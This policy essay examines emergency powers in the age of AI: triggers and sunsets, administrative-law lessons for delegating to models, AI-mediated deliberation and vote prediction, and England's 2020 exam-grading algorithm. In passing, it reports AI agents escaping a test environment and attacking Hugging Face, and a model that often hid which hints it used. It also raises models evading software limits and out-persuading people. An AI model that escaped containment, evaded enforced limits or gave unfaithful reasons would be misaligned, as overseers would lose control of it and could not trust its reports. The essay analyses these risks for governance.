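Stock exchanges have gone further by deciding in advance when to halt trading. American exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, with the approval of the market regulator. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it stops for the day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020. No official had to decide whether the panic was bad enough to stop trading, and traders knew the rules beforehand.

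A badly chosen threshold can do harm, however. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016, with a pause at 5 per cent and closure at 7 per cent. It closed the markets on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the scheme that night. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. The rule was only a few days old, so the regulators lost little by withdrawing it.

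Circuit breakers suit markets because everyone can see the index, the measure is brief and trading can resume afterwards. The nearest equivalent in the hospital case is a half-hour block on traffic between regions, which the statute could impose automatically. A two-day disconnection would be poorly suited to an automatic trigger, because its effects on patients vary too much to be measured by one number.

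The trigger is also harder to measure than a share index. Somebody has to decide whether a crashed computer is a case of the virus, and if the AI system makes that judgment, it controls when its own powers begin. The Roman Republic addressed a similar problem by letting a consul appoint a dictator for up to six months but not appoint himself. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators over three centuries, none of whom stayed beyond the term. For the hospitals, engineers who do not depend on the AI system should confirm the infections that trigger its temporary powers.

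### Rules for agencies, applied to models

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies with more expertise than their own. A food safety agency employs chemists, and most of the legislators who created it and the judges who review its decisions cannot check the chemistry. The agency may also drift from its purpose, for instance by growing too close to the companies it regulates. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws five lessons from the law that deals with these problems. He is writing about the governance of AI, not about emergencies, and calls his analysis preliminary. But an official who relies on an AI system with more expertise about a virus is in much the same position as a legislator who relies on the chemists.

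His first lesson is that the problem is manageable. Legislatures and courts can adjust how much they interfere with an agency, since too much interference wastes its expertise and too little lets it pursue its own aims. They do not always agree on the right balance. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to agencies' readings of the laws that empower them.

The next lesson is to delegate only for specific and limited purposes. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it wants an agency to decide a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that humans might have to design some things themselves, or closely supervise their design, including thresholds for critical risks and rules for autonomous weapons. This lesson carries over well to AI, because a ministry can give an agency instructions and hope that it obeys,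 but it can give an AI system login credentials that work only for one kind of order. Such a limit is reliable only if the model cannot alter or evade the software that enforces it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment that should have contained them.

Caputo's third lesson is that procedure can partly make up for a lack of understanding. A judge who can't assess an agency's science can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons instead of inventing them afterwards. The check on evidence also works for an AI system, because a ministry can log which incident reports the system read. The check on reasons is weaker. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and found that the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used them. Newer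 models may behave differently. Caputo hopes that techniques for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually show more about its reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until then, a court should treat a model's stated reasons as a summary of the case for the order, which the official then has to adopt or reject.

The fourth lesson is public participation. Public comments on an agency's proposed rules bring in local knowledge and make the rules more legitimate. There is no time to collect comments during the official's hour, but the ministry could do so well beforehand by running the AI system on several hundred invented attacks, publishing its recommendations and asking hospitals and patients to comment. An agency could hardly preview its own future decisions this way. The real attack might still differ from all the invented ones.

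Caputo argues that relying on somebody else's expertise is often sensible, since no legislature could do all the work of its agencies. In his example, AI systems do the research for the thresholds at which a company must test a model for danger, and an accountable human decides whether to accept them. With a model, though, it is hard to know how far the expertise extends. A system's success with 50 ordinary computer viruses is much weaker evidence of how it would handle an attack designed by another AI system than of how it would handle another ordinary virus.

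Administrative law also relies on features of agencies that models lack. A minister can dismiss the head of an agency, and Congress can cut its budget or summon its staff. These controls have no equivalent for a model, so the ministry and the supplier have to answer for it instead. An agency's staff and habits also change slowly, while a supplier can replace a model overnight. If Parliament approves a system in 2026 after reading its test results, that approval should not extend automatically to whatever the supplier installs in 2027. The statute could authorise a tested version and require new tests for any replacement.

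### Limits on AI emergency powers

So far the delegate has been an AI system that helps manage an emergency, but a governor might also use emergency powers because of an AI system. Kevin Frazier considered this case for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in October 2026. He notes that legislators wrote many American state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. The laws often cover any "man-made" threat to life or property, and many let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. Public fear could tempt governors to use these powers, and Frazier cites a poll in which 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity.

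He would limit the powers in four respects:

- **Trigger:** a governor would need objective, verifiable findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved.
- **Approval:** a declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- **Duration:** every renewal would need a new vote and new evidence.
- **Scope:** legislatures would list the tools available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping, such as seizing property.

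Frazier says that none of this would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. That is true of the last three limits, but more doubtful of the trigger, since it could take days to establish which company's system was involved. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only a week after it had ended, so a governor who had to wait for an independent finding about the cause would have missed it. It would be quicker to base the trigger on observable effects, such as hospitals losing their records, and leave the cause for the ratification vote.

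California's experience shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), a 2025 state law defines catastrophic risk as involving 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than a billion dollars of theft or damage. Companies have to report incidents only if they involve deaths, injuries or such a catastrophe. This trigger is clear, but advocates of tougher rules consider it too high and want it lowered to cover hacking by escaped AI agents. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to include "loss-of-control incidents" and how to require an emergency "kill switch".

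*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a 23 November post on the trade blog Bureau of AI, argues that proposals in California and Congress would allow emergency shutdowns without defining what triggers them. None of the proposals had become law. A low threshold would catch more incidents early but also produce more false alarms, so it should allow only mild measures. An unexplained intrusion by an AI agent might justify an order to preserve records and report within hours, while shutting a system down should require evidence of serious harm.

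If the trigger is vague, politicians can also argue about whether the emergency has already begun. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech on 2 December 2026. The speech had no legal effect, but the Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* warned that such language could make people less willing to believe in a real emergency later. Cato generally opposes AI regulation, but the warning would apply to any government that relied on a vague definition.

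### Old laws and new crises

A legislature can name only the crises it can imagine. When a different crisis occurs, officials search existing law for a power that seems to fit. This raises the question of whether people consented to the measure when their representatives passed the law decades earlier.

England's first coronavirus lockdown was based on a 1984 Act that Parliament had updated in 2008. In urgent cases, the Act lets ministers make regulations without a prior vote, but both Houses must approve them within 28 days, not counting recesses. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the Act allowed a national lockdown. The US Supreme Court was stricter. In 2021 it blocked a nationwide eviction ban that a federal health agency had based on a 1944 law. In 2026 it held that a statute presidents had used for economic sanctions did not let Trump impose tariffs, as The Detroit News'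 *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) recounts.

Judges in such cases decide whether the words of an old law cover a new measure. Whether people consented to the measure is a slightly different question, and a general phrase may be weak evidence that they did. American state constitutions contain an extreme example. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* finds that 35 of them still have Cold War clauses, written to keep government running after a disaster, and considers how they might apply to an AI emergency. The voters who approved those clauses were presumably thinking of nuclear war.

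A statute may clearly authorize a minister to disconnect hospitals without specifying who or what judges whether that is necessary. Legislators who passed such a statute in 2010 would have pictured a minister taking advice from engineers. If the ministry now acts on a model's recommendation, they have consented to the order but arguably not to that way of reaching it. Parliament could quickly fix this by adding a clause on AI advice, but only if it notices the gap before an attack.

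For crises that nobody has foreseen, a legislature could create a deliberately weak general power. It might last 48 hours, allow only measures that officials can reverse, and recall the legislature automatically. Some crises would need more than that, and officials would then have to break the law and ask for forgiveness. The legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have defended this because it avoids creating legal precedents for oppressive measures. Ackerman thought that officials who treated breaking the law as a virtue might keep doing it.

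### Voting on something that has already happened

Approval after the fact is a weaker form of consent than a vote beforehand. England's lockdown regulations had been in force for 39 days when the House of Commons debated them. Members could approve or reject them but not amend them. Rejecting them would have ended the lockdown without putting anything in its place, so even a member who thought the rules badly drafted had reason to vote for them.

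The same would happen on the afternoon after the hospital order. By then staff would have moved to paper forms and sent ambulances elsewhere, and a vote to cancel the order might cause as much confusion as the order did. Legislators would also rely on information from the ministry, which may come from the same AI system that recommended the order. The statute could reduce these problems by letting Parliament amend individual measures, as South Africa's Assembly can partly do. It could also require the ministry to present at least one workable alternative, and evidence from hospitals as well as from the system.

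AI could also produce emergency orders faster than a legislature can review them. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, issued nearly 200 executive orders in the first months of the pandemic. At half an hour each, a legislature would need 100 hours to review 200 orders, or more than twelve eight-hour days. A ministry with a capable drafting system could produce that many in an afternoon. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. If every order lapses unless legislators approve it, a government that issues far more than they can review will lose most of them.

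Some consequences of a crisis decision cannot be undone by a later vote. Under the South African bill, when the Assembly strikes down a regulation, anything officials have already done under it remains valid. This protects people who relied on the rule, but anyone it harmed needs another remedy. Ackerman proposed full compensation for people whom the state detained by mistake. A hospital could likewise recover the cost of two days of cancelled operations, and a patient could recover the price of private treatment. Nobody can compensate a patient who died while waiting, so for orders that risk lives, consent followed by review relies heavily on how well legislators and officials prepared the advance consent.

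### Emergencies that outlast the crisis

Sunsets are supposed to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent. Their record is mixed.

| Emergency | Who could renew it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Israel, from 1948 | Parliament, yearly since the 1990s | Still in force |
| France, after the Paris attacks of 2015 | Parliament | Almost two years |
| South Africa, COVID-19 state of disaster | A minister, monthly | Just over two years |
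| Pennsylvania, COVID-19 | The governor, every 90 days | 15 months |
| Michigan, COVID-19 | Both houses, after 28 days | Almost seven months |

These cases are not typical, since most emergencies after storms and floods end within weeks and attract no attention. But the table suggests that requiring a vote is not enough to end an emergency promptly. Governments in Israel and France usually had a majority in parliament, and their parliaments kept renewing the emergencies. Israeli ministers also used the powers for matters unrelated to security. All 204 emergency regulations they issued between 1974 and 1982 concerned labour disputes and the economy.

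Michigan's legislature, controlled by the governor's opponents, refused to extend the state's emergency beyond 30 April 2020. Postell recounts in a law journal article that the governor then rescinded the emergency and declared the same one again. She also relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. The state's Supreme Court ruled against her in October, but within days the state health department had issued mask rules and limits on gatherings under a different statute. The Detroit News counts 30 Michigan laws that give officials emergency powers. The author's organisation helped to bring the court case, but the dates support the point that a strict limit on one power may only lead a government to use another. The legislature repealed the 1945 law in 2021 through a citizens' petition that the governor could not veto.

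South Africa's government avoided its strict emergency rules from the start of COVID-19 by declaring a state of disaster instead of a state of emergency, which would have required a vote after 21 days. A state of disaster lasts three months, according to the Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions' *Emergency Laws and Regulations in South Africa* (2016). After that, a minister could extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice, according to IOL's *National State of Disaster extended to April 15* (2022). There were 21 such extensions, according to SABC News' *National State of Disaster extended for the last time*. A state of disaster gave the government fewer powers over basic rights, which is some justification for looser control, but those powers were still enough to impose a national lockdown.

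After Pennsylvania's governor vetoed attempts to end the COVID-19 emergency, the legislature put constitutional amendments to the voters. In May 2021, voters approved the change, under which emergencies end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Elsewhere, legislators proposed more than 300 measures in 45 states that year to limit governors' emergency powers, according to Reason's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022).

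Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, thinks that many of these changes went too far. Sixteen states, with about 43 per cent of the US population, shifted power from governors to legislatures, and some now limit emergency declarations to as little as ten days. He imagines tornadoes hitting Kentucky, where a declaration lapses after 30 days unless a part-time legislature convenes and extends it. Without an extension, the state's response and federal aid would stall. He adds that gerrymandered legislatures may represent a minority of voters, while a governor answers to the whole state. Schwab was Pennsylvania's general counsel, so he is not a neutral observer, and he concedes that nobody has yet tested whether the changes have made responses worse. Pennsylvania reopened Interstate 95 in Philadelphia 12 days after a fire destroyed part of it in June 2023, which suggests that a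 short limit can be workable.

Schwab's proposals would fit the hospital statute. Under them, an emergency declaration would automatically call the legislature into session, so no governor or party leader could prevent a vote by not convening it. The executive would have to report more, and legislators could revise particular orders without ending the emergency.

Emergency powers may persist even when a sunset works. In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that originally had a sunset, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. France ended its state of emergency in November 2017, but Parliament had just copied several of the measures into ordinary law. *Permanent Emergency* lists among them security perimeters, warrantless restrictions on movement and the closure of religious establishments.

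An AI system bought for an emergency could outlast it in the same way. After two months, the ministry may have moved its night staff to other work and stopped maintaining the old procedure, so switching the system off would seem riskier than keeping it. Parliament could set an expiry date for the system's login credentials as well as for the order, and require the ministry to keep enough trained staff to manage without the system. A finance minister would probably question the annual cost after the first winter without an emergency.

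## Using AI to speed up deliberation and contestation

Passing a statute beforehand moves slow work out of the hour an official has to decide. Another response to the legitimacy floor keeps that work within the hour and uses AI to try to speed it up. A system that can read 300 incident reports in a minute could also read 3,000 messages from patients, draft a hospital's objection or estimate how the public would vote. If it did these things well, it might also shorten authorisation and objection, the two stages that faster analysis hardly affects.

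### Common ground in fifteen minutes

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. It mediates by consulting each person privately and then proposing a text they might all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

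Each participant had five minutes to write a short opinion. One language model drafted candidate statements, and a second model predicted how each member of the group would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. Participants then ranked these and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce new versions, which the group also ranked. Each member then chose between the old winner and the new one. A round took about 15 minutes.

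In 75 groups, one trained member acted as a rival mediator to the AI and was promised a bonus for each statement the others preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional.

Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. The gap between the shares of members on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Tessler and colleagues also saw views converge in rounds that the human mediator won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. They got similar results from an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as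 a representative sample, but only these 200 were.

Fifteen minutes is very quick for a public consultation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and patient groups praised the new rules, but the process took 20 years.

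| Process | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| US kidney allocation rules | Patients, doctors, advocates | 20 years |
| Ordinary citizens' assembly | People chosen by lottery | Up to nine months, over several weekends |
| Online assembly with the Habermas Machine | 200 people in small groups | Three weekly one-hour sessions, for nine questions |
| One question with the Habermas Machine | About five people | 15 minutes |

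However, the slower processes did more. The kidney consultation produced a rule that hospitals could apply, and an ordinary citizens' assembly hears from experts, which the online assembly did not. The Habermas Machine also cannot check facts, so five people who don't know that a blood bank shares the hospitals' connection might quickly agree on the wrong decision.

AI speeds up only the mediator's part of deliberation. The system wrote its statements in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. If a person took four minutes over each of the two drafts, a round would last about 23 minutes instead of 15. Participants spend nearly all of the 15 minutes reading, writing and ranking, and a better model would not shorten that time. According to *Habermolt* (2026), human attention therefore still limits how many people take part.

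The criticism stage helps dissenters most, though a ministry in a hurry could skip it to save several minutes. Minority opinions had a weight of about 29 per cent in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and about 36 per cent after the criticisms. Participants preferred the revised statement roughly two-thirds of the time.

### From five people to a million

To reach 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests dividing them into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find a common statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for the ten clusters. The tables can work at the same time, but a cluster has to wait for its tables to finish. If every level takes 15 minutes and combines ten groups into one, then for *N* people:

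time = 15 minutes × log₁₀ *N*

A thousand people would need 45 minutes and a million would need 90. This is a best case because it assumes that a million people are awake, online and willing to take part at the same moment, and that a procedure designed for groups of about five works just as well with ten. Tessler and colleagues say the approach still needs real-world testing.

The system could also drop the concerns of small groups with a lot to lose between levels. Suppose 4 per cent of the 1,000 people depend on regular dialysis. With random seating, about two-thirds of the tables would have no dialysis patient, and the system might drop the concerns raised at the other tables as minor at the next level. The ministry could reduce this risk by giving dialysis patients tables of their own.

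Summarising everyone's views in one step has a similar weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested several language models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions, and the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports AI summaries mainly because they could replace the trained teams who now read and sort contributions, but it also treats the loss of minority views as a hard technical problem.

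Some political theorists object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, so a system that optimises for agreement may work against the free exchange of reasons that he valued. Palomo Hernández argues that the target, the training data and the method of combining opinions each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues wrote in the 2024 paper, however, that a group statement can record several views. Even so, a list of who objects and why would be more useful to the hospital official than a paragraph that everyone can sign.

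Simpler tools have been used outside the laboratory for longer. Taiwan used Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements, to gather opinions on regulating Uber, and the United Nations has used a similar system called Remesh in peacebuilding. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and found that the projects shared several assumptions but rarely stated them. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

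### Help with objecting

AI can probably save more time on contestation. For example, the ministry can give a second AI system the draft order and the incident reports and ask for a short list of reasons the order might be wrong. The second system should read all 300 original reports rather than the first system's summary, because the summary omits the 12 mentions of the appointment-booking program.

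In an experiment by Saunders and others, cited in Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper, AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. Early results from ongoing research also suggest that a debate between AI systems works better than a single criticism. Two systems trained on similar material may still overlook the same thing. The second system's arguments can improve the decision, but they do not count as contestation because nobody affected by the order has instructed that system.

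AI could also help the people affected. A hospital's own AI assistant could compare the ministry's disconnection order with the statute and the hospital's records, find the right duty officer and draft an objection with the evidence attached. The hospital could even instruct it in advance to object at once to any such order and mention the blood bank. Somebody would still have to check that the hospital's machines have not been compromised.

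Someone also has to decide each objection. Abiri argues that people accept a second look as credible when they can easily bring a challenge, an impartial reviewer considers it and the result can put things right. AI mainly speeds up bringing the challenge. If 40 hospitals file objections within ten minutes and one duty officer needs 15 minutes for each, the last hospital waits ten hours. If an AI system finds that 25 of the objections raise the same problem with the booking program, the officer can answer them together and make 16 decisions in four hours. A second officer would cut that to two. Abiri also wants published timelines, so the ministry might promise a reply within two hours and employ enough officers to keep the promise.

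When AI makes it easy to object, some objections will be unfounded. A manager who dreads cancelling operations could use AI to write a good case for an exemption even if the hospital's machines are infected, so the ministry should ask for evidence it can check, such as a scan result. The ministry could also let an AI system grant exemptions but have a person decide every refusal. That would work for measures where a wrong exemption does little harm, but here one infected hospital could spread the virus again.

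### Predicted preferences and votes

The ministry could take people out of the process altogether by having an AI system predict how a sample of citizens would vote on the order, based on information such as their survey answers, earlier opinions or interviews. The Habermas Machine already does something similar when it predicts how participants will rank statements, but the participants then rank the leading statements themselves.

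*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes how accurately AI can now predict people's votes and survey answers. Remesh fills in votes that participants did not cast, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 per cent. In a 2024 study by Park and others, a language model read the transcript of a roughly two-hour interview with each participant and then answered survey questions as that person would. It scored 85 per cent relative to how consistently the participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, so its raw accuracy was lower. Models given only demographic facts showed more racial and ideological bias in their predictions.

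These tests mostly cover questions people already have some view on. Hardly anyone has a view on disconnecting a region's hospitals until they learn what it involves, and Revel and Pénigaud stress that people's preferences depend on how and when they are asked.

Perfect predictions would not settle the matter either. Revel and Pénigaud give an example from voting theory that fits the hospital case. Seven people rank three options: disconnecting the region, switching off the booking program, and waiting.

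| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Disconnect | Switch off program | Wait |
| 2 | Switch off program | Wait | Disconnect |
| 1 | Wait | Switch off program | Disconnect |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the ministry disconnects the region, with four of the seven votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, switching off the program wins by nine points to eight. Somebody has to choose the counting rule, and data about these seven people cannot determine which one is right.

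Revel and Pénigaud then ask why a sufficiently good system should not replace voting. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer called Multivac interviews one citizen and then decides who will govern. Their main objection to such a system is that consent must be informed. Voters can see that each ballot counts once, but hardly anyone can follow how a language model turns a paragraph into a score, and people cannot commit themselves to something they do not understand.

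Many voters could not explain how their own country turns votes into seats, which weakens this objection a little. But any party can hire somebody to repeat that calculation and get the same answer. Rerunning a model's prediction shows only that the model gives the same output, not whether the prediction about the voter is correct.

They also argue that citizens should share control equally. Nobody can verify that the model gave every contribution the same attention, or hold it responsible for the result. Finally, people authorise a government conditionally and can withdraw their support, but few would feel qualified to contradict a system they believed was far wiser than they were.

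In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predicted rankings and letting them correct any errors, as a partial remedy. That would answer much of the objection about informed consent, but a person who has read about the order, considered the alternatives and corrected the ranking has in effect voted, and has taken as long as voting would.

*Habermolt* explores a different arrangement, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* argues for this on the grounds that mediation tools only modestly widen participation. A representative that I instruct and can dismiss is closer to consent than a prediction made without my knowledge. But if it approves the hospital order while I am asleep, it is relying on instructions I gave earlier for other purposes. This is a personal version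 of advance authorisation, and it raises the same doubt about whether a general permission covers a particular measure.

Revel and Pénigaud would use AI syntheses of public opinion as a compass rather than a binding decision. The official could treat predictions the same way. If the system predicts strong opposition from dialysis patients, the official can call a dialysis unit before signing.

### Consent from a persuasive machine

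An AI system that helps people form a view can also change it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

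AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to human speed and human-length messages, coached experts could match it. A government consulting the public in an emergency would want the fast version, which is also more persuasive.

A chatbot can persuade people without manipulating them. Someone who supports an emergency order after learning how fast a virus is spreading may have deliberated well. But the level of approval may depend on what the ministry told its chatbot to do. Suppose the chatbot explains the order to 500 randomly chosen people and 75 per cent approve. If a chatbot told to oppose the order would have left only 40 per cent in favour, the 75 per cent figure is poor evidence of whether people accept the order. The ministry could test this by giving half the group a chatbot told to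 oppose the order. The smaller the gap in approval between the two halves, the more weight their approval deserves.

AI can also weaken contestation, because a hospital that contacts the ministry to object may reach an assistant that talks it out of objecting. The ministry can design its assistant to avoid this, since AI can help people without changing their opinions. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which an assistant suggested messages to one person in a heated political conversation, who could accept, change or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither person's policy positions changed. The trial used an older and less capable model, so a ministry would need to run a similar test on its own system.

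### A panel on call

Governments can prepare citizens, as well as laws, for emergencies that recur. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels framework for AI companies and regulators. The framework ranks arrangements by how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process, such as a panel of citizens chosen by lottery.

| Level | What the panel does | Hospital example |
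|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The ministry decides alone |
| 1 | Advises | The ministry asks a panel for its view on an extension |
| 2 | Decides, unless the authority amends or vetoes by a set procedure | The panel's decision stands unless the minister vetoes it |
| 3 | Decides, with no veto | The panel's decision binds the ministry |
| 4 | Meets automatically under stated conditions and decides | Any order longer than two days goes to the panel |
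| 5 | Is part of a system that also decides when and how panels are used | Citizens' bodies can change the two-day rule |

Ovadya and colleagues offer a list of questions to help an authority choose a level. The need for a time-critical response can favor a higher or a lower level. An authority can design a process to fit a deadline, and a level 4 process can use procedures set in advance to handle urgent situations that occur regularly, but a short deadline rules out some complex processes. The need for an emergency response favors only a lower level. These are the judgments of people who design such processes, not the results of tests in emergencies.

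Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms, shows that a standing body can do this kind of regular work. Ovadya and colleagues place those decisions at level 4, but note that Meta did not design the board to represent the public.

If computer viruses hit hospitals every winter, Parliament could choose 50 citizens each autumn, let them question engineers and patients, and have them practise on invented attacks. Whenever the ministry wanted to extend an order, the panel would meet online. Its members would already understand the subject, so an AI mediator could help them reach a decision within an hour or so.

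Suppose a similar virus then attacks water-treatment plants for the first time. The hospital panel could still meet, but it would know nothing about water, and nobody would have settled which decisions it may make. Its members might need a day to understand a decision that the official has to make in an hour. Meanwhile, the ministry would have to rely on whatever general power Parliament had already granted.

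### How far the floor drops

AI reduces the minimum time needed for contestation more than for other steps. A hospital that needed six hours to challenge the order might need two or three with AI, mostly to check its own machines and wait for the duty officer. More officers would shorten the wait further.

An AI system might shorten the later accountability inquiry by searching the ministry's records. Using one to argue against an order before it is issued adds a few minutes, because the official has more to consider.

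AI reduces the minimum time needed least when people must consent to an unfamiliar measure. It can translate an explanation of the order into forty languages and sort a million replies, but people still have to consider the arguments and decide. A ministry that predicts public opinion or uses a persuasive chatbot can report an approval figure much sooner, because it has skipped some or all of that deliberation. If a measure has to take effect within the hour, consent has to come from a law or a panel that people set up before the crisis.

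## Algorithmic decisions in the COVID-19 emergency and how the public judged them

In the spring of 2020, few governments had passed laws or set up panels to decide how software could be used in a pandemic, but public bodies used it anyway. England's exam regulator calculated grades for cancelled exams, and a hospital group in California used a formula to choose who got the first vaccines. Greece used a program to choose which arriving travellers to test, and Togo used phone records to find people who needed emergency cash. The English and Californian schemes collapsed within days of releasing their results, while the Greek and Togolese ones did measurably better than the alternatives available to officials at the time.

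None of the four used a language model. Each made the same narrow decision thousands of times, unlike an official who gives a single order to disconnect a region's hospitals. They also aren't a representative sample, because emergency software mostly attracts attention when it fails publicly or when its developers publish the results. They are useful as evidence because they helped or harmed real people and someone measured the effects.

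### Grades for exams that nobody took

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled England's summer exams on 18 March 2020. They included A levels, which students usually take at 18 and on which universities base their offers. Ofqual, the exam regulator, later told MPs that it had preferred to hold the exams with social distancing. Instead it had to produce grades without exams, and ministers told it to keep overall results close to those of previous years.

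Ofqual asked teachers to give the grade each student would most likely have got and to rank the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), schools submitted more than five million of these grades and rankings in June. The grades were generous. At A level, 13.9 per cent of entries would have got the top grade, A*, up from 7.7 per cent in 2019, and 65 per cent would have got a B or better, up from 51 per cent. Most teachers interviewed said they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools had been more generous than others, so accepting every grade would have penalised students with strict teachers.

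The regulator therefore adjusted the grades school by school. Ofqual illustrates the method with a school that entered 35 students for one A level.

1. **Look up the school's past results.** Over the previous three years, 42.7 per cent of its students got a B or better.
2. **Compare this year's students with their predecessors.** Going by how students nationally had done with similar results at 16, 38.3 per cent of the school's past students should have got a B or better. For this year's group the figure is 43.7 per cent, so the group looks stronger by 5.4 points.
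3. **Add the difference.** The regulator had earlier results for only 89 per cent of this year's group, so it scales the 5.4 points down: 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4 = 47.5 per cent.
4. **Hand out grades down the teachers' ranking.** Since 47.5 per cent of 35 is 16.6, the first 17 students get a B or better.

The eighteenth student gets a C, even if the teachers proposed an A. The last student fails, because 4 of the school's previous 89 students had failed and the calculation leaves about 3 per cent of the new group below the lowest pass. A final step adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of students near a boundary. A student's own record could improve their position only through the teachers' ranking.

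If a school had fewer than about 15 students in a subject, averaged across 2020 and earlier years, Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and in the smallest groups it left those grades unchanged. It did this because the results of four students can't be reliably predicted from the results of the previous four. But the teachers' grades were generous, so students in small groups benefited. About 72 per cent of schools offering Latin had groups small enough for the rule to apply, compared with 9 per cent of those offering maths. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at fee-paying schools, 2.0 at comprehensives and 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. The gaps between types of school vary every year, but the rule for small groups probably explains part of the 2020 gap.

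Students received their A-level results on 13 August. Of 718,276 grades, 58.7 per cent matched what the teachers had proposed and 39.1 per cent, or about 280,000, were lower. Most of these were one grade lower, but about 25,000 were lower by two or more. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4 per cent of the final grades were within one grade of the teachers' proposals, but one grade often decides whether a student gets a university place.

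Ofqual had tested the method on data from 2019. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90 per cent of students' grades to within one grade either way. The test left out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject, and it assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly, because no rankings existed for 2019. The 2020 grades could not be checked afterwards, and Ofqual acknowledged that no one would ever know whether some students would have done better in an exam.

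### Four days in August

Scotland published its own model-based results on 4 August and withdrew them on 11 August. On 9 August, Ofqual's chair defended the English method in a newspaper article, *The fairest possible way to recognise students' achievements this year* (Taylor, 2020). Ministers then promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening.

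On Monday the government abandoned the calculated grades. Its announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, gave students the grade their teachers had proposed, or the calculated one if that was higher. Williamson said there was "more inconsistency and unfairness than can be reasonably resolved through an appeals process". The number of possible appeals supports his claim. If students had appealed a tenth of the 280,000 lowered grades and each appeal had taken an hour, the exam boards would have had to do 28,000 hours of work before universities filled their places.

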